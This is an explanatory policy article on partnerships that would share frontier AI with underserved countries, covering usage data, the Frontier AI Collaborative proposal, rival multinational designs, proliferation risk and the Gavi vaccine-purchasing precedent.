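# Public-private partnerships to share frontier AI with underserved societies, and the risk of spreading dangerous capabilities

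## Who lacks access to frontier AI, and what sharing it involves

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time. Most are large language models, programs that learn from enormous amounts of text and can then write, translate, tutor, program and carry out long tasks on a computer. A handful of companies build them, nearly all in the United States and China. Underserved societies are countries or communities that AI products reach poorly because of income, infrastructure, language or skills. Many are also short of doctors, teachers and engineers, so they might gain a great deal from AI that can do part of that work.

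Several proposals would have governments, companies and foundations jointly buy or build frontier AI systems and distribute them. One is the Frontier AI Collaborative, which Lewis Ho and co-authors proposed in 2023. These proposals are a form of benefit sharing, which *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing* (Dennis, Manning and colleagues, 2025) defines as efforts to support and speed up international access to AI's economic or wider social benefits. Frontier models can also help people attack computers or misuse biology, so a scheme that widens access may spread those abilities.

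### What it takes to build and run a frontier model

A language model is a very large set of numbers, called parameters or weights, which start out random. During training, the developer's software gives the model a stretch of text, has it predict what comes next, and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the error. The software repeats this trillions of times. The developer then trains the model further on worked examples, human ratings and problems with checkable answers, so that it learns to follow instructions and reason through tasks.

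All this takes computing power, or compute, mainly from specialised chips. A large training run can occupy tens of thousands of these chips for weeks or months, in data centres that use as much electricity as a town. Including salaries and failed experiments, one model can cost hundreds of millions of dollars, which the developer has to spend before earning anything from it. Few manufacturers make the best chips, and the US government restricts their export. Engineers who have managed a run of this size are scarce. Companies that already sell a successful model can spend the income on the next one, which makes it hard for newcomers to catch up. In January 2025 Dennis and colleagues listed the United States and China as the main countries at the frontier, with companies in France, Canada and the United Arab Emirates trying to reach it.

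Using a trained model once costs far less than training it. The chips that run the model need enough memory to hold its weights, but they can be in a data centre on another continent while the user types on a cheap phone. A country can therefore use frontier AI without building any. The World Bank's *The AI wave is global. Readiness is not* argues that developing economies have most to gain from "small AI", meaning affordable tools for particular tasks, adapted to local languages and needs.

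### Who is online, and who uses AI

The International Telecommunication Union (ITU, 2026), the UN agency for digital technologies, estimates that 6.3 billion people, 76% of the world's population, use the internet. The share is 93% in high-income countries and 32% in low-income ones. Lack of coverage explains little of this gap, since about 97% of people live within range of at least a 3G signal. Roughly a fifth of the world's population has a signal but does not use the internet. Some have no device. In low-income countries, 57% of people aged ten and over own a mobile phone, compared with more than 95% in high-income countries. Others cannot afford the data. A basic mobile data plan costs 1.2% of average national income per head in the median economy but 6.1% in the median least developed country, about three times the usual affordability target of 2%.

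ITU's headline share of people online includes anyone who uses the internet, however slow the connection, and doesn't cover AI. 5G networks reach 86% of people in high-income countries and 4% in low-income ones, and the average mobile subscription in high-income countries carries about six times as much data as one in low-income countries.

The widest estimate of AI use comes from Microsoft, which tracks the share of people aged 15 to 64 who used a generative AI product in a given period. In March 2026, according to Microsoft's *Global AI Diffusion Q1 2026 Trends and Insights* (2026), the United Arab Emirates led with 70.1%, followed by Singapore with 63.4%. The United States, home of most of the leading developers, came 21st with 31.3%. The worldwide share was 18.8% in the next quarter, according to *微软报告：全球劳动年龄人口AI采用率2026Q2达18.8%，环比增长1%* (2026), a summary of Microsoft's results by the Chinese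 technology site IT之家. The table compares Microsoft's figures for the Global North (broadly, the richer countries) and the Global South. The last two columns are calculated from the first two.

| Period | North | South | Gap in points | North ÷ South |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First half of 2025 | 22.9% | 13.1% | 9.8 | 1.75 |
| Second half of 2025 | 24.7% | 14.1% | 10.6 | 1.75 |
| January to March 2026 | 27.5% | 15.4% | 12.1 | 1.79 |
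| April to June 2026 | 28.8% | 16.2% | 12.6 | 1.78 |

Microsoft describes the gap as widening, and in percentage points it is, because poorer countries started from a lower base. But use grew by about a quarter in both groups over the year, so the ratio between them has barely changed, and poorer countries are not catching up.

Microsoft derives the numbers from anonymised data from its own products, then adjusts for each country's mix of devices, internet use and population. The adjustment is probably largest in countries where people go online by phone and seldom use a Windows computer, which are often poor. Microsoft also counts a student who asked a chatbot one question the same as a programmer who uses one all day.

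Other methods give very different answers. Whitehead (2026), in *Kenya Records World's Highest AI Usage at 97.5%*, compares two results for Kenya. In one survey, 97.5% of online adults reported using an AI tool in the past month, the highest rate in the world, while another major report put Kenyan use at 8.7%. The survey excludes people who are offline, but that cannot explain the whole gap. Even if only a third of Kenyan adults were online, 97.5% of them would be about 32% of all adults. Surveys of internet users tend to recruit the keenest ones, which may account for some of the rest. A single national figure for AI use deserves little trust until one knows which population it covers.

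Anthropic, the US company that makes the Claude models, publishes a third measure. Its usage index divides a country's share of activity on Claude.ai by its share of the working-age population, so a score of 1 means use is proportional to population. In the September 2025 edition, Singapore scored 4.6 and Canada 2.9, compared with 0.36 for Indonesia, 0.27 for India and 0.2 for Nigeria. The World Bank's *From predictions to practice* reports that high-income countries averaged 2.02, about four times the rate of middle-income countries, and that no other income group reached 1. A very large country can still be one of a company's biggest markets even if most of its people have never used the product. Anthropic found that India accounted for 5.8% of all Claude.ai use in November 2025, second only to the United States.

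The index is based on anonymised transcripts of actual conversations (Anthropic, 2026), so it can show what people use a model for as well as how many use it. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *India Ranks Among Top Claude Users But Anthropic Flags Widening AI Divide* reports that coursework is most common in the lowest-income countries, while personal use is highest in richer ones. The same article quotes the researchers as seeing "no evidence that low use countries are catching up", or that the leaders are pulling away, which is consistent with the flat ratio in Microsoft's data. But the index covers only one company's product, and people in poorer countries may well prefer a free competitor.

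Researchers disagree about how far income explains these differences in AI use. Anthropic reported that a 1% rise in income per head goes with a 0.7% rise in Claude use per head. At that rate, a country twice as rich would have about 60% more use per person. Strauss (2026), in *Does GDP per Capita Really Predict AI Adoption?*, reanalyzed the company's data and found that the relationship does not hold among middle-income countries, where much of the world's population lives. If Strauss is right, middle-income countries have more room to raise their use of AI without first becoming richer.

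### Why an available model goes unused

ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude are already on offer in most countries, as Dennis and colleagues point out, and one of the objections they consider is that benefit sharing may be redundant because the market will spread AI anyway. The figures above tell against the strong version of that objection. Something stands between an available product and a person who uses it, and usually it is several things at once:

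- Connection: a hosted model is out of reach for anyone without a steady link to the data centre that runs it.
- Electricity: phones, network masts and clinic computers all stop when the power does, and 11% of people in the Global South have no supply at all by Microsoft's figures.
- Price: a user has to pay for the device and the data plan, and often for a subscription that the seller priced for richer customers.
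- Language: models learn mostly from text in a few widely written languages and perform worse in many others.
- Skills: people need to know how to put a request and, harder, how to spot a wrong answer.
- Institutions: a health ministry or school system needs records, managers, a budget and rules on who answers for mistakes before a model can change how it works.

Economists use the term absorptive capacity for the skills, institutions and infrastructure that a society needs to benefit from access. Microsoft's data allow a rough estimate of how much it matters. In the Global South, 65.7% of people use the internet, 48.2% have basic digital skills and 15.4% used AI in early 2026. In the Global North, the figures are 90.1%, 70.1% and 27.5%. Dividing AI users by people with digital skills gives 32% in the South and 39% in the North, a much smaller difference than the one in overall use. The underlying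 statistics come from different agencies and years, but they suggest that most of the gap in AI use reflects differences in internet access and digital skills, which a partnership that only hands out accounts would not address.

Developers can do more on their own about language than about any other barrier. AI use in South Korea rose by about five percentage points in the second half of 2025, and Microsoft links the increase to the release of GPT-5, an OpenAI model with substantially better Korean. But South Korea already had fast networks and a well-educated population, and a better model will do less where those are missing.

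### Five things a partnership could share

Dennis and colleagues sort the options for benefit sharing into sharing the resources for developing AI, giving access to finished systems, and sharing the financial proceeds. When assessing risk, it helps to rank these options by how much control passes to the recipient.

The most limited form of sharing is a finished application, such as a reading tutor or a tool that checks a nurse's treatment plan. The recipient can use it for its purpose and little else. A provider that runs the application on its own servers can shut it down at any time, and even a copy on a local computer tends to work less well once updates stop. Dennis and colleagues regard applications aimed at the United Nations' development goals, along with basic digital infrastructure, as promising and low-risk enough to fund immediately.

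With hosted access, the recipient uses the general-purpose model itself, which stays on the provider's computers. People use it through an app, or through a programming interface (API) that lets local companies build their own products with it. They can apply it to almost any task the provider allows. Because the provider keeps the weights, it also controls the model safeguards, which are the refusals, filters, monitoring and identity checks that limit what users can do. The provider can also raise the price, close an account or leave a country overnight, and its government can force it to do so.

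With an open-weight model, by contrast, the developer publishes the trained parameters, and anyone may download, run and alter them. A university can train the model further on a local language, and a hospital can keep patients' data on site. Users need no further permission from the developer, and the developer cannot recall the copies. Nor can it enforce safeguards on them, because a user with modest technical skill can train the model to stop refusing harmful requests. Users still have to pay for hardware, and the largest open models need several data-centre chips to run at all.

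Compute and know-how let the recipient build its own models, or at least adapt existing ones on a large scale. A donor can cancel rented time on a remote cluster within hours. If the recipient has chips in a national data centre and engineers who have learned to use them, it keeps both when the donor withdraws, although the chips age and replacements may need an export licence.

Money gives the recipient the most discretion. It might come as a cash transfer, as shares in AI companies or through a global development fund, and a government could spend it on any of the other four or on power lines and teachers. A donor can withhold future instalments but has little control over money already paid. However, the recipient cannot buy a model that no company is willing, or allowed, to sell.

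The level of access needed depends on why it is being shared. Some of the actors that Dennis and colleagues describe want economic growth and better services, and a reliable hosted model may be enough for them. Others want technological self-determination, meaning a say in how AI develops and some protection from dependence on foreign suppliers, and hosted access gives them very little of either. A third group, which includes the leading AI states, hopes to win allies and markets or to secure agreement on safety rules. The power to withdraw access is useful to this group because it lets them make access conditional on good behaviour. Recipients may experience that power as coercion, which Dennis and colleagues list among the hazards of benefit sharing.

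### Proliferation

Proliferation is the spread of dangerous capabilities to more states, groups or individuals. The word comes from nuclear policy, and the comparison with nuclear weapons explains why people worry most about cyberattacks and biology. A nuclear bomb requires enriched uranium or plutonium, which is hard to make and which inspectors can count, whereas a cyberattack requires a computer, a connection and the skill to find and exploit a flaw in a program. Language models are good at this, partly because they can try an attack, see at once whether it succeeded and try again. The same flaw may exist in millions of machines, and defenders have to repair all of them.

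The concern in biology is scale, because pathogens reproduce and a small release could in principle become an epidemic, while vaccines take months at best. Much of the relevant knowledge and equipment is already in ordinary use in medicine and research. A large part of the remaining obstacle is practical skill, such as knowing why an experiment failed. A model that acts as a patient expert tutor might reduce that obstacle, but experiments are needed to determine by how much. Biology and cybersecurity are both dual-use, meaning they have peaceful and harmful uses. For example, a bank checking its own systems for security flaws and a thief planning to exploit them could send a model the same request.

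Researchers use two measures, uplift and marginal risk. Uplift is how much better a person does a given task with an AI model than a similar person does without it. Marginal risk is the risk that a release adds to what people can already do with existing tools, including search engines, textbooks and older models. A model may give a novice considerable uplift over internet access alone but pose little marginal risk if an equally capable model is already free to download.

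Subsidised access to a commercial model, with the same safeguards, probably adds little marginal risk. The barriers that keep a rural clinic from using AI do little to stop a skilled attacker with a good connection and a credit card, who can already subscribe. The added risk could be greater if a partnership releases model weights, weakens identity checks or supplies a model that its developer had held back. Dennis and colleagues also warn of a less direct danger, that sharing could intensify competition between developers and so make them less careful.

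### What makes a partnership

A public-private partnership is a standing arrangement in which governments or international bodies share money, decisions and work with companies. Foundations and charities often take part too. Global health has used such partnerships for decades to get medicines and vaccines to countries that drug companies would otherwise serve late or not at all.

In an ordinary sale, a ministry might buy ten thousand subscriptions. The company decides what the product is, the ministry decides whether to pay, and neither has any obligation to the other once the contract ends. A bilateral aid project links one donor government with one recipient for a few years. The donor's priorities usually shape the project, and any company involved is a contractor. An intergovernmental body such as the International Atomic Energy Agency can last for generations and bind its members to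 rules. Its members are states, so companies may advise it but do not vote.

A partnership gives companies a role in making decisions. The case for this is unusually strong in AI, because private firms own the frontier models and have most of the expertise, while governments control public money, schools, hospitals and export licences. The obvious objection is that a company could vote on whether the partnership buys that company's products.

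## The proposal for a Frontier AI Collaborative

*International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart et al., 2023) proposed the Frontier AI Collaborative as one of four international bodies. The other three would build scientific consensus about AI, set safety standards and carry out safety research. Only the Collaborative would be responsible for getting advanced AI to people who lack it. The proposal is a few pages long and leaves much undecided, including whether the Collaborative would be a new organisation or a new task for an existing one.

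Ho and colleagues want companies in the partnership because frontier AI is expensive to develop. The Collaborative could contract for access to existing models or pay developers to make more suitable ones. Four of the eleven authors worked at Google DeepMind or OpenAI, which would be obvious suppliers. The proposal has no rules for dividing votes between governments and companies, so it does not address the risk that suppliers would vote for their own products.

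The precedents for the Collaborative come from global health and nuclear technology. Gavi and the Global Fund pay for vaccines and medicines in poorer countries. The International Atomic Energy Agency's nuclear fuel bank and the Atomic Development Authority, which the United States proposed after the Second World War, are attempts to put a dangerous technology under international control. The Collaborative could likewise aim to spread useful technology to people whom the market neglects, or to give a broad group of states legitimate access to powerful AI in the hope of making the world safer.

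### What companies leave undone

Ho and colleagues give three reasons why private developers may serve some groups badly.

One problem is that frontier AI systems may not suit underserved societies. A model may handle the local language poorly, reflect foreign values or work inefficiently in local conditions. Companies have little commercial reason to fix this where customers are poor, since collecting speech recordings in a small language costs money and brings in few subscriptions. The Collaborative would pay for the work and ask local businesses, charities and governments what they need. It could borrow Gavi's advance market commitment, a binding promise to buy a product at a set price if someone develops it. The product might be a speech model that reaches a certain accuracy in Hausa.

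Price also limits access. In January 2025, according to Dennis and colleagues, a ChatGPT Plus subscription cost $20 a month everywhere, so a year's subscription cost at least a fifth of average annual income in low-income countries. Moderate use of a leading model through its programming interface cost about $18 a month, or 9% of monthly GDP per head in India and 17% in Ethiopia. These percentages are probably too high by now because prices for a given amount of text have been falling quickly, but people also tend to use more when new models appear. The Collaborative would pool money from member states and development programmes and charge users what they could afford.

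Companies could in principle do this themselves by charging less in poorer countries, as Netflix and Microsoft do. Dennis and colleagues doubt that AI developers would cut prices much. Some already run at a loss to attract users, and customers in rich countries could fake their location to get the discount. A partnership would have less trouble with this if it supplied known institutions, such as a health ministry, instead of the general public.

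The last reason is that companies limit how deeply outsiders can access their models, partly to stop competitors from sending a model thousands of questions and training a cheaper imitation on the answers. The same limits stop a university that wants to rework the model for local crops or diseases. Ho and colleagues say less about the remedy for this problem than for the others. Presumably the Collaborative would negotiate deeper access by contract, but a company that fears imitation would want a high price or strict controls. Their argument has also weakened since 2023, because developers have released capable open-weight models that a university can alter without permission.

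The Collaborative would also train people and build the infrastructure they need to use what it supplies. It would therefore do much more than a purchasing agency and cost much more to run.

### Access as a reward for safety commitments

Ho and colleagues call the second aim "more speculative". It includes offering membership of the Collaborative and the use of its technology to states that join a governance regime. In return, those states might regulate AI more strictly or limit its military development.

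The trade is meant to solve a collective action problem. Every state is safer if all follow common safety standards, but each can save money or help its own companies by ignoring them while others comply. A reward that only compliant states receive gives each state a reason to comply. Dennis and colleagues compare this to Atoms for Peace, a 1950s American programme that offered help with civilian nuclear technology. *Sharing the AI Windfall* makes a similar case from the viewpoint of the US government, which could offer states monitored access to private frontier models to draw them into a coalition on safe development.

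Access works as a reward only if a state cannot get it by other means and the provider can take it away. Hosted access can be taken away, but anyone in most countries can already buy it from the company. Anyone can download an open-weight model, and the provider cannot take it back. The Collaborative would have to offer something extra, such as a large subsidy, technical support or a model that is not on public sale. A subsidy is fairly safe but may not be enough to change a government's policy. A restricted model is a stronger inducement, but it spreads more dangerous capabilities.

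Access to the Collaborative's models is also a weaker incentive for the states whose behaviour matters most. Ho and colleagues observe that safety rules need above all to cover countries with companies at the frontier, and those countries have the least need of the models. A country with no AI industry would accept the bargain more readily but has less to give up. Its agreement could still be useful, because if it stayed outside, it might let foreign developers build data centres there to escape regulation elsewhere.

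The Collaborative might also stabilize competition between states. A government that expects to be at a rival's mercy if it loses the race to powerful AI has a strong incentive to cut corners on safety. If a neutral coalition had comparable systems and shared them with its members, losing would matter less. However, Dennis and colleagues cite models of such races in which sharing has the opposite effect. A state too far behind to compete might join the race once shared technology brought it closer to the leaders. A coalition that rents its models from American companies is also hardly neutral, since the US government could cut off its access. To be neutral, the Collaborative would probably have to build its own models.

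Its systems could also protect people directly, which is the part of the second aim that depends least on diplomacy. Experts would get early access to capable models to study the threats that other models were likely to pose. The Collaborative could use its AI to repair security flaws in critical infrastructure, detect disinformation campaigns or check whether developers were obeying the rules. Ho and colleagues think this would be most valuable if training costs fall sharply, and they cite estimates that the computing cost of reaching a fixed level of performance drops about tenfold every two years. At that rate, a dangerous model that costs $100 million to train today would cost about $1 million in four years. Early access would give defenders that time to prepare before many more groups could afford such a model.

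States sometimes share protective technology with rivals. The United States gives satellite-tracking data to other governments, including China's, because a collision in orbit endangers everyone's satellites. Software flaws also pose a shared risk, since the same program may run in hospitals on every continent, but a list of unrepaired flaws is far more useful to an attacker than the position of a satellite.

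### Two doubts about the Collaborative

Ho and colleagues are unsure that the Collaborative would work. They have doubts about its first aim because the obstacles to benefiting from AI "run much deeper than access alone", and Microsoft's figures on internet use and digital skills support this view. They conclude that the Collaborative would need close ties to existing development organisations and a large capacity for non-AI work, including schooling, infrastructure and support for local firms. They expect this to cost a lot and do not know whether it would be an effective way to promote development.

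A model could help the nurses in a rural district and still be a poor use of money if the same amount would have connected the district to the electricity grid. Ho and colleagues do not estimate the benefit per dollar of either AI access or alternatives such as electricity.

They also doubt whether anyone can spread the benefits of frontier AI without spreading its dangers. The most powerful systems may be general-purpose, dual-use and hard to contain. Once many people use a model, outsiders can train an imitation on its answers, and thieves have more chances to copy its weights from the computers that run it. The problem is worse for protective uses, because the models best suited to defence may also be the most harmful if stolen.

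To reduce this risk, Ho and colleagues recommend a clear mandate and members who understand the dangers of the models, including those still in development, and accept what those dangers mean for how the models are distributed. The Collaborative would need strong security, especially to limit the spread of its model weights. It might also have to exclude states that are likely to use AI for non-peaceful purposes, or admit only states that had joined a governance regime.

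These measures make the first aim harder to achieve. If the weights stay in a few secure places, recipients get hosted access without the freedom to modify the model that the Collaborative was supposed to provide. Excluding an aggressive government also excludes its citizens, who may be as badly served as anyone. A poor country might fail a membership test simply because it has no AI regulator, although the standards body in the same proposal would help such countries set one up. Excluding hostile states also doesn't prevent misuse by criminals in friendly ones. Preventing that requires model safeguards, which whoever runs the model has to maintain.

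Much of the conflict comes from giving one organisation both aims. A reading tutor or a tool for checking prescriptions may work well on a model a year or two behind the frontier, but a coalition that hopes to influence the race between great powers needs one close to the best. The proposal allows the Collaborative to pursue either aim, and if it pursued only the first, it could avoid handling the most dangerous systems.

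Ho and colleagues think the Collaborative may be "a viable way of spreading AI benefits" but question whether it would do more for underserved communities than other development programmes. They also find it unclear whether the Collaborative could viably hold powerful technology under legitimate control. That would depend on pursuing systems powerful enough to affect international stability while keeping dangerous ones from spreading.

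### Five objections to benefit sharing

Two years later, Dennis and colleagues, writing for the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a British research organisation, examined benefit sharing more broadly. They identify three motives for sharing. Two of these, economic growth and geopolitical advantage, roughly match the Collaborative's two aims. The third, technological self-determination, fits less well because members would still depend on someone else's models. They also describe three routes to sharing, of which the Collaborative would mainly use access to finished systems.

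They also raise five objections to benefit sharing in general, and each applies to the Collaborative in a different way.

#### It may be redundant

The market may spread AI without a partnership. People in more than 150 countries had downloaded versions of Meta's Llama 2, an open-weight model, and leading models were getting cheaper to use. Dennis and colleagues reply that significant use was still expensive relative to poor people's incomes, and that a partnership could bring the benefits sooner.

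The objection is strong against a Collaborative that only resells accounts, but much weaker against one that funds work on neglected languages, trains teachers or adapts a model to the drugs a clinic stocks. But much of this is ordinary development work, and existing agencies may have more experience with it than a new body devoted to AI.

#### It may be intractable

Under benefit sharing, governments and companies pay for something that mostly helps others. In 2023 only five of 31 OECD countries exceeded the long-standing UN target of giving 0.7% of national income in aid. Taylor and Tan note in their 2025 essay *Public AI is the new multilateralism* that development finance and humanitarian aid are declining. Sharing one resource may also achieve little without the others, for example if a country receives computing power but has no engineers to use it.

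The Collaborative could partly solve this problem because buying the use of a model costs far less than training one. But providing access to many people is still expensive. In 2024, the United States pledged $100 million to a partnership for wider access to AI in developing countries. At early 2025 prices, that sum would buy a year of ChatGPT Plus for about 417,000 people, with nothing left for training or internet connections. That budget could make a difference to one country's health workers, but not to the population of a continent.

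#### It may increase risk

Dennis and colleagues think the harm from misuse and careless competition could in some cases outweigh all the benefits. Their main remedy is structured access, a form of hosted access that limits how far users can change the model's behaviour. A shared version could have stricter safeguards than the commercial one.

This works well for a Collaborative that buys hosted access. Such a Collaborative would also add no new competitor at the frontier, although its payments would help existing competitors grow. The objection would apply fully to a Collaborative that trained its own frontier model.

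#### Rival states may limit it

Governments restrict technologies they consider strategic, as the US does by limiting exports of advanced chips. Dennis and colleagues expect sharing to be most contentious when AI matters most for national power. In theory, a company could share a model without the capabilities that worry security agencies, but these are hard to separate from general skill at programming or biology. A weaker model would also bring fewer benefits.

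Governments can also have geopolitical motives for sharing AI. The US export credit agency finances foreign purchases of American AI, though it approved only about $8 million for this between January 2020 and September 2023. A government that wants allies and markets may well pay for other countries' access, but it will choose recipients that serve those aims, as it would under the trusted partners scheme that G7 leaders discussed in June 2026. Tech Policy Press' *The Politics of AI Benefit Sharing* warns that designing these schemes around American interests could concentrate power further while doing little for poorer countries' access or autonomy. An international Collaborative could choose recipients by need, but it could share only the models that a supplier's government allowed it to.

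#### It may become a means of coercion

A country that depends on foreign AI for its hospitals and tax office is vulnerable if the provider threatens to withdraw the models. A powerful state could also restrict technology that would otherwise spread through trade, then demand concessions for lifting the restriction. Even safety rules made in good faith can leave lasting inequality. Dennis and colleagues give the example of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which many states without nuclear weapons have come to resent.

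They suggest credible guarantees and a real role for recipients in designing the schemes. Poorer countries currently have little say. A UN advisory body examined seven major AI governance initiatives outside the UN and found that the G7 members had joined all seven, while 118 countries had joined none. The Collaborative could provide some of this by giving recipients votes, buying from several suppliers and promising long notice before any service ended.

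But those guarantees conflict with the Collaborative's second aim. Access rewards good behaviour only if a state can lose it for bad behaviour, and the incentive grows stronger the more the state depends on that access. States that have to follow the safety rules may see a threat where the states that write them see an incentive. I don't expect any drafting to remove this conflict, but a partnership could limit it by never making basic health or education services conditional on good behaviour.

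### Building a shared model instead

Other designs would have countries train a model together. The economic case is that training costs the same however many people use the model, so it makes sense for countries to share that cost, and each can then run the model as much as it needs. *Can mid-sized economies come together to build frontier AI?* compares training to writing a book and use to printing copies.

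In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Belfield (2024) proposes a partnership of the US government, its allies and leading Western AI and chip companies. The members would include Britain, some EU countries, Japan, South Korea, Taiwan, Canada and Australia. They would share the cost of very large computing clusters in the United States, and the US government would make the main decisions after consulting the others. Belfield compares the arrangement most closely to the F-35 fighter, which allies help fund and can buy in return. Users in member countries would access the partnership's model through a central interface, or the partnership would send the model's weights to licensed organisations, which would be inspected to prevent copying.

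Belfield also proposes a stronger version of trading access for compliance, in which only countries with internationally certified regulation of frontier AI could import the most advanced chips. Chips suit this better than models because only a handful of manufacturers make them and nobody can download them. The plan assumes that AI progress will keep requiring more computing power, and Belfield accepts that it would be much less useful if better algorithms removed that need.

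In a footnote on poorer countries, Belfield mentions the moral argument that everyone shares the risks of AI and so should share its benefits. Belfield also suggests that these countries might strike a bargain, since misuse of AI on their territory could threaten rich countries too, but leaves the question of what bargaining power they have to further research.

*A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry and colleagues, 2025) proposes a partnership to reduce dependence on the United States as well as China. Its members would be "bridge powers", meaning countries with many researchers and considerable data and computing power, but not enough to stay at the frontier alone. The paper projects that the cost of a leading training run will rise from about $0.5 billion in 2025 to $6.6 billion in 2028, and that of a leading cluster from $3 billion to more than $20 billion.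 Members would pool their resources and license the resulting models, possibly in proportion to what each had contributed.

A large middle-income country with many engineers might qualify as a bridge power, but most low-income countries would not, and those with little to contribute would receive little under proportional licensing. Abecassis and colleagues argue in a note that a multinational project would spread its technology more widely than a single state would, because members with different interests would find it harder to agree to withhold it. That is plausible, but non-members would still have no right to the technology.

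The third design is named after Airbus, the aircraft manufacturer that France and Germany created, later with Spain and Britain, to compete with Boeing. *Airbus for AI* (Tan, Jackson and colleagues, 2025) proposes a Public AI Company owned by national laboratories and firms. The company would do the expensive early training jointly, and each national partner would adapt the model to its own languages and run it in local data centres. The paper recommends starting with four laboratories and existing open models, because the company does not need a $2 billion frontier model for its first product.

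Public AI's *An Airbus for AI* (2025) names Canada, Germany, Japan, Singapore, South Korea, Spain, Sweden, Switzerland, France and the UK as possible members, along with other middle powers. It describes the plan as a laboratory "for the rest of the world", but every country it names is rich. Poorer countries would gain from the company's basic models, which Taylor and Tan want it to make freely available for anyone to build on. They point to Apertus, an open Swiss model that people around the world can use for free because organisations in several countries, including Norway, Singapore and Australia, have pooled the computing power to run it.

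| Design | Members | Who controls the model | What poorer countries get |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier AI Collaborative | A broad group of states, perhaps with safety conditions | Supplying companies, or the Collaborative if it builds its own | Subsidised access, training and infrastructure |
| US-led allied partnership | The US, its allies and large companies | Mainly the US government | Nothing definite |
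| Bridge-power partnership | Mid-sized economies with strong AI resources | The members jointly | Perhaps wider diffusion later |
| Airbus for AI | Rich middle powers at first | Nobody, once the weights are public | Free models, but no vote |

Releasing models freely would reach the most people outside the membership, but the company could not recall a model that turned out to be dangerous or offer access as a reward for joining a safety regime. If the project ever caught up with the frontier, its members would have to choose between free release and controlled access, and their security agencies would probably press for control.

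The collaborative may not catch up, and Anton Leicht, a fellow at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, thinks middle powers are in no position to compete at the frontier. In *The Moonshot*, he notes that even well-funded American firms just behind the leaders are struggling, and that xAI now rents computing power to its competitor Anthropic. He recommends a simpler exchange in *Anton Leicht on how middle powers avoid losing everything*, an interview from June 2026. A country would quickly build data centres and offer the capacity to American AI companies, in return for a contract guaranteeing that any model on sale in the United States would be on sale there too. That could suit a country with money and spare electricity, but most underserved societies have neither.

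## How Gavi and COVAX bought and shared vaccines

Gavi, the Vaccine Alliance, has helped poor countries obtain vaccines since 2000 and is one of the models for the Frontier AI Collaborative. Before 2000, children in poor countries often waited ten years or more for vaccines already in use in rich countries.

### Who decides and who pays

Gavi's board has 28 seats. In the October 2025 list published by Gavi (2025), donor governments held five and the countries that receive vaccines held five. The Gates Foundation, UNICEF, the World Health Organization (WHO), the World Bank, civil society groups and research institutes had one each. Vaccine manufacturers had two, one for industrialised countries and one for developing countries. Nine independent members and the chief executive filled the rest. According to Gavi (2026), independents make up a third of the voting members, which implies 27 votes,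 two of them for industry. Manufacturers can argue for their products at board meetings, but they need many other members to agree before Gavi buys anything.

Donors pledge money to Gavi in five-year rounds. MOPAN, a network of governments that assesses international organisations, puts direct contributions at 77% of Gavi's funding. The other 23% comes from financial instruments, mainly IFFIm, a facility that sells bonds backed by governments' long-term pledges. Gavi can spend the money from investors on vaccines right away, and the donors repay the investors over many years.

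A country applies to Gavi for a particular vaccine, and independent experts review the application. Gavi adds up the expected demand across countries, and UNICEF buys most of the vaccines. A manufacturer then receives one large, predictable order instead of dozens of small, uncertain ones. In 2020 Gavi paid $2.90 a dose for the vaccine against pneumococcus, a bacterium that causes pneumonia and meningitis. *Advance Market Commitments* (Kremer, Levin and Snyder, 2020) reports that lower-income countries in the Americas paid at least $12 and the US government paid $137. Bulk buying cannot explain the whole price gap, because many countries in the Americas also buy jointly, through a regional fund. Manufacturers accept a low price from the poorest countries partly because they earn their profits elsewhere.

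### Paying a share, then leaving

Every country that receives vaccines from Gavi pays part of the cost, and Gavi's *What is co-financing?* sets out the current rules. The poorest countries pay a flat 20 cents a dose for most routine vaccines. Once a country's income passes the World Bank's low-income line, its contribution rises by 15% a year, which doubles it in about five years. A country has eight years to start paying the full cost once its national income per head exceeds $2,300 and it is paying at least 35%. Recipient countries paid a record $302 million in 2025.

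Nineteen countries had stopped receiving Gavi support by 2022, including India, Indonesia and Viet Nam. Two of them, Angola and Timor-Leste, became eligible again in 2026, when the board raised the income threshold to reduce the risk of countries leaving too early. Gavi lists 56 eligible countries. Some manufacturers have promised to offer countries that leave prices close to Gavi's for a limited time, which makes the rise in cost less sudden.

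The Global Fund, which pays for work against AIDS, tuberculosis and malaria, gives recipients more choice. It tells each country roughly how much it can expect. A committee of officials, charities and people affected by the diseases then proposes how to spend the money, on anything from drugs to laboratory staff. The Fund pays in instalments and can hold back later ones if the programme misses its targets. Its board approved $10.78 billion for country allocations in 2026–2028, according to Djoko Kamgain's *Global Fund Board's 54th Meeting*. For AI, this method would let a ministry ask for electricity or training before a model.

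### A promise to buy pneumococcal vaccine

In 2007 the WHO estimated that pneumococcus killed more than 700,000 children under five in developing countries each year. Children in rich countries already had a vaccine, and versions covering the strains common in poor countries were in late trials. But companies had little reason to build factories large enough to supply these countries, which had so little money.

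Vaccine companies face what Kremer and colleagues call a hold-up problem. A company must pay for research and a factory before it negotiates a price. After that, buyers can push the price down towards the cost of making one more dose, since the company would rather sell cheaply than not at all. A company that foresees this builds too small a factory, or none. An advance market commitment, which Kremer and colleagues helped design, addresses the problem by fixing the terms before the company invests.

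Britain, Canada, Italy, Norway, Russia and the Gates Foundation pledged $1.5 billion. The scheme opened in 2009 and had three main terms:

1. Companies competed for ten-year contracts to supply part of a projected need of 200 million doses a year.
2. Each winner agreed to charge no more than $3.50 a dose.
3. In return it received a share of the $1.5 billion equal to its share of the 200 million doses, paid as a bonus on its early sales.

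GSK and Pfizer each promised 30 million doses a year in the first round. That was 15% of the projected need, so each secured 15% of the fund, or $225 million. Tying the money to promised capacity mattered because, with a plain bonus per dose, a single supplier could have kept its factory small and still collected the whole fund, only more slowly.

By 2016 the pneumococcal vaccine had reached 60 of the 73 eligible countries, and annual deliveries were enough for more than 50 million children. Kremer and colleagues estimate that it has saved 700,000 lives. They acknowledge that nobody knows what would have happened without the commitment, so they compare it with rotavirus vaccine, which Gavi bought over roughly the same period without one. Coverage in Gavi countries caught up with the world average almost five years faster for pneumococcal vaccine than for rotavirus vaccine. At the slower rotavirus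 pace, 67 million fewer infants would have received the pneumococcal vaccine.

That large difference is based on a comparison with one other vaccine. *Unjournal Evals*, a set of outside reviews of the paper, suggests further checks on the estimates. The second evaluation published by Gavi concluded that the commitment had sped up use of the vaccine, but found it plausible that demand would have been high anyway.

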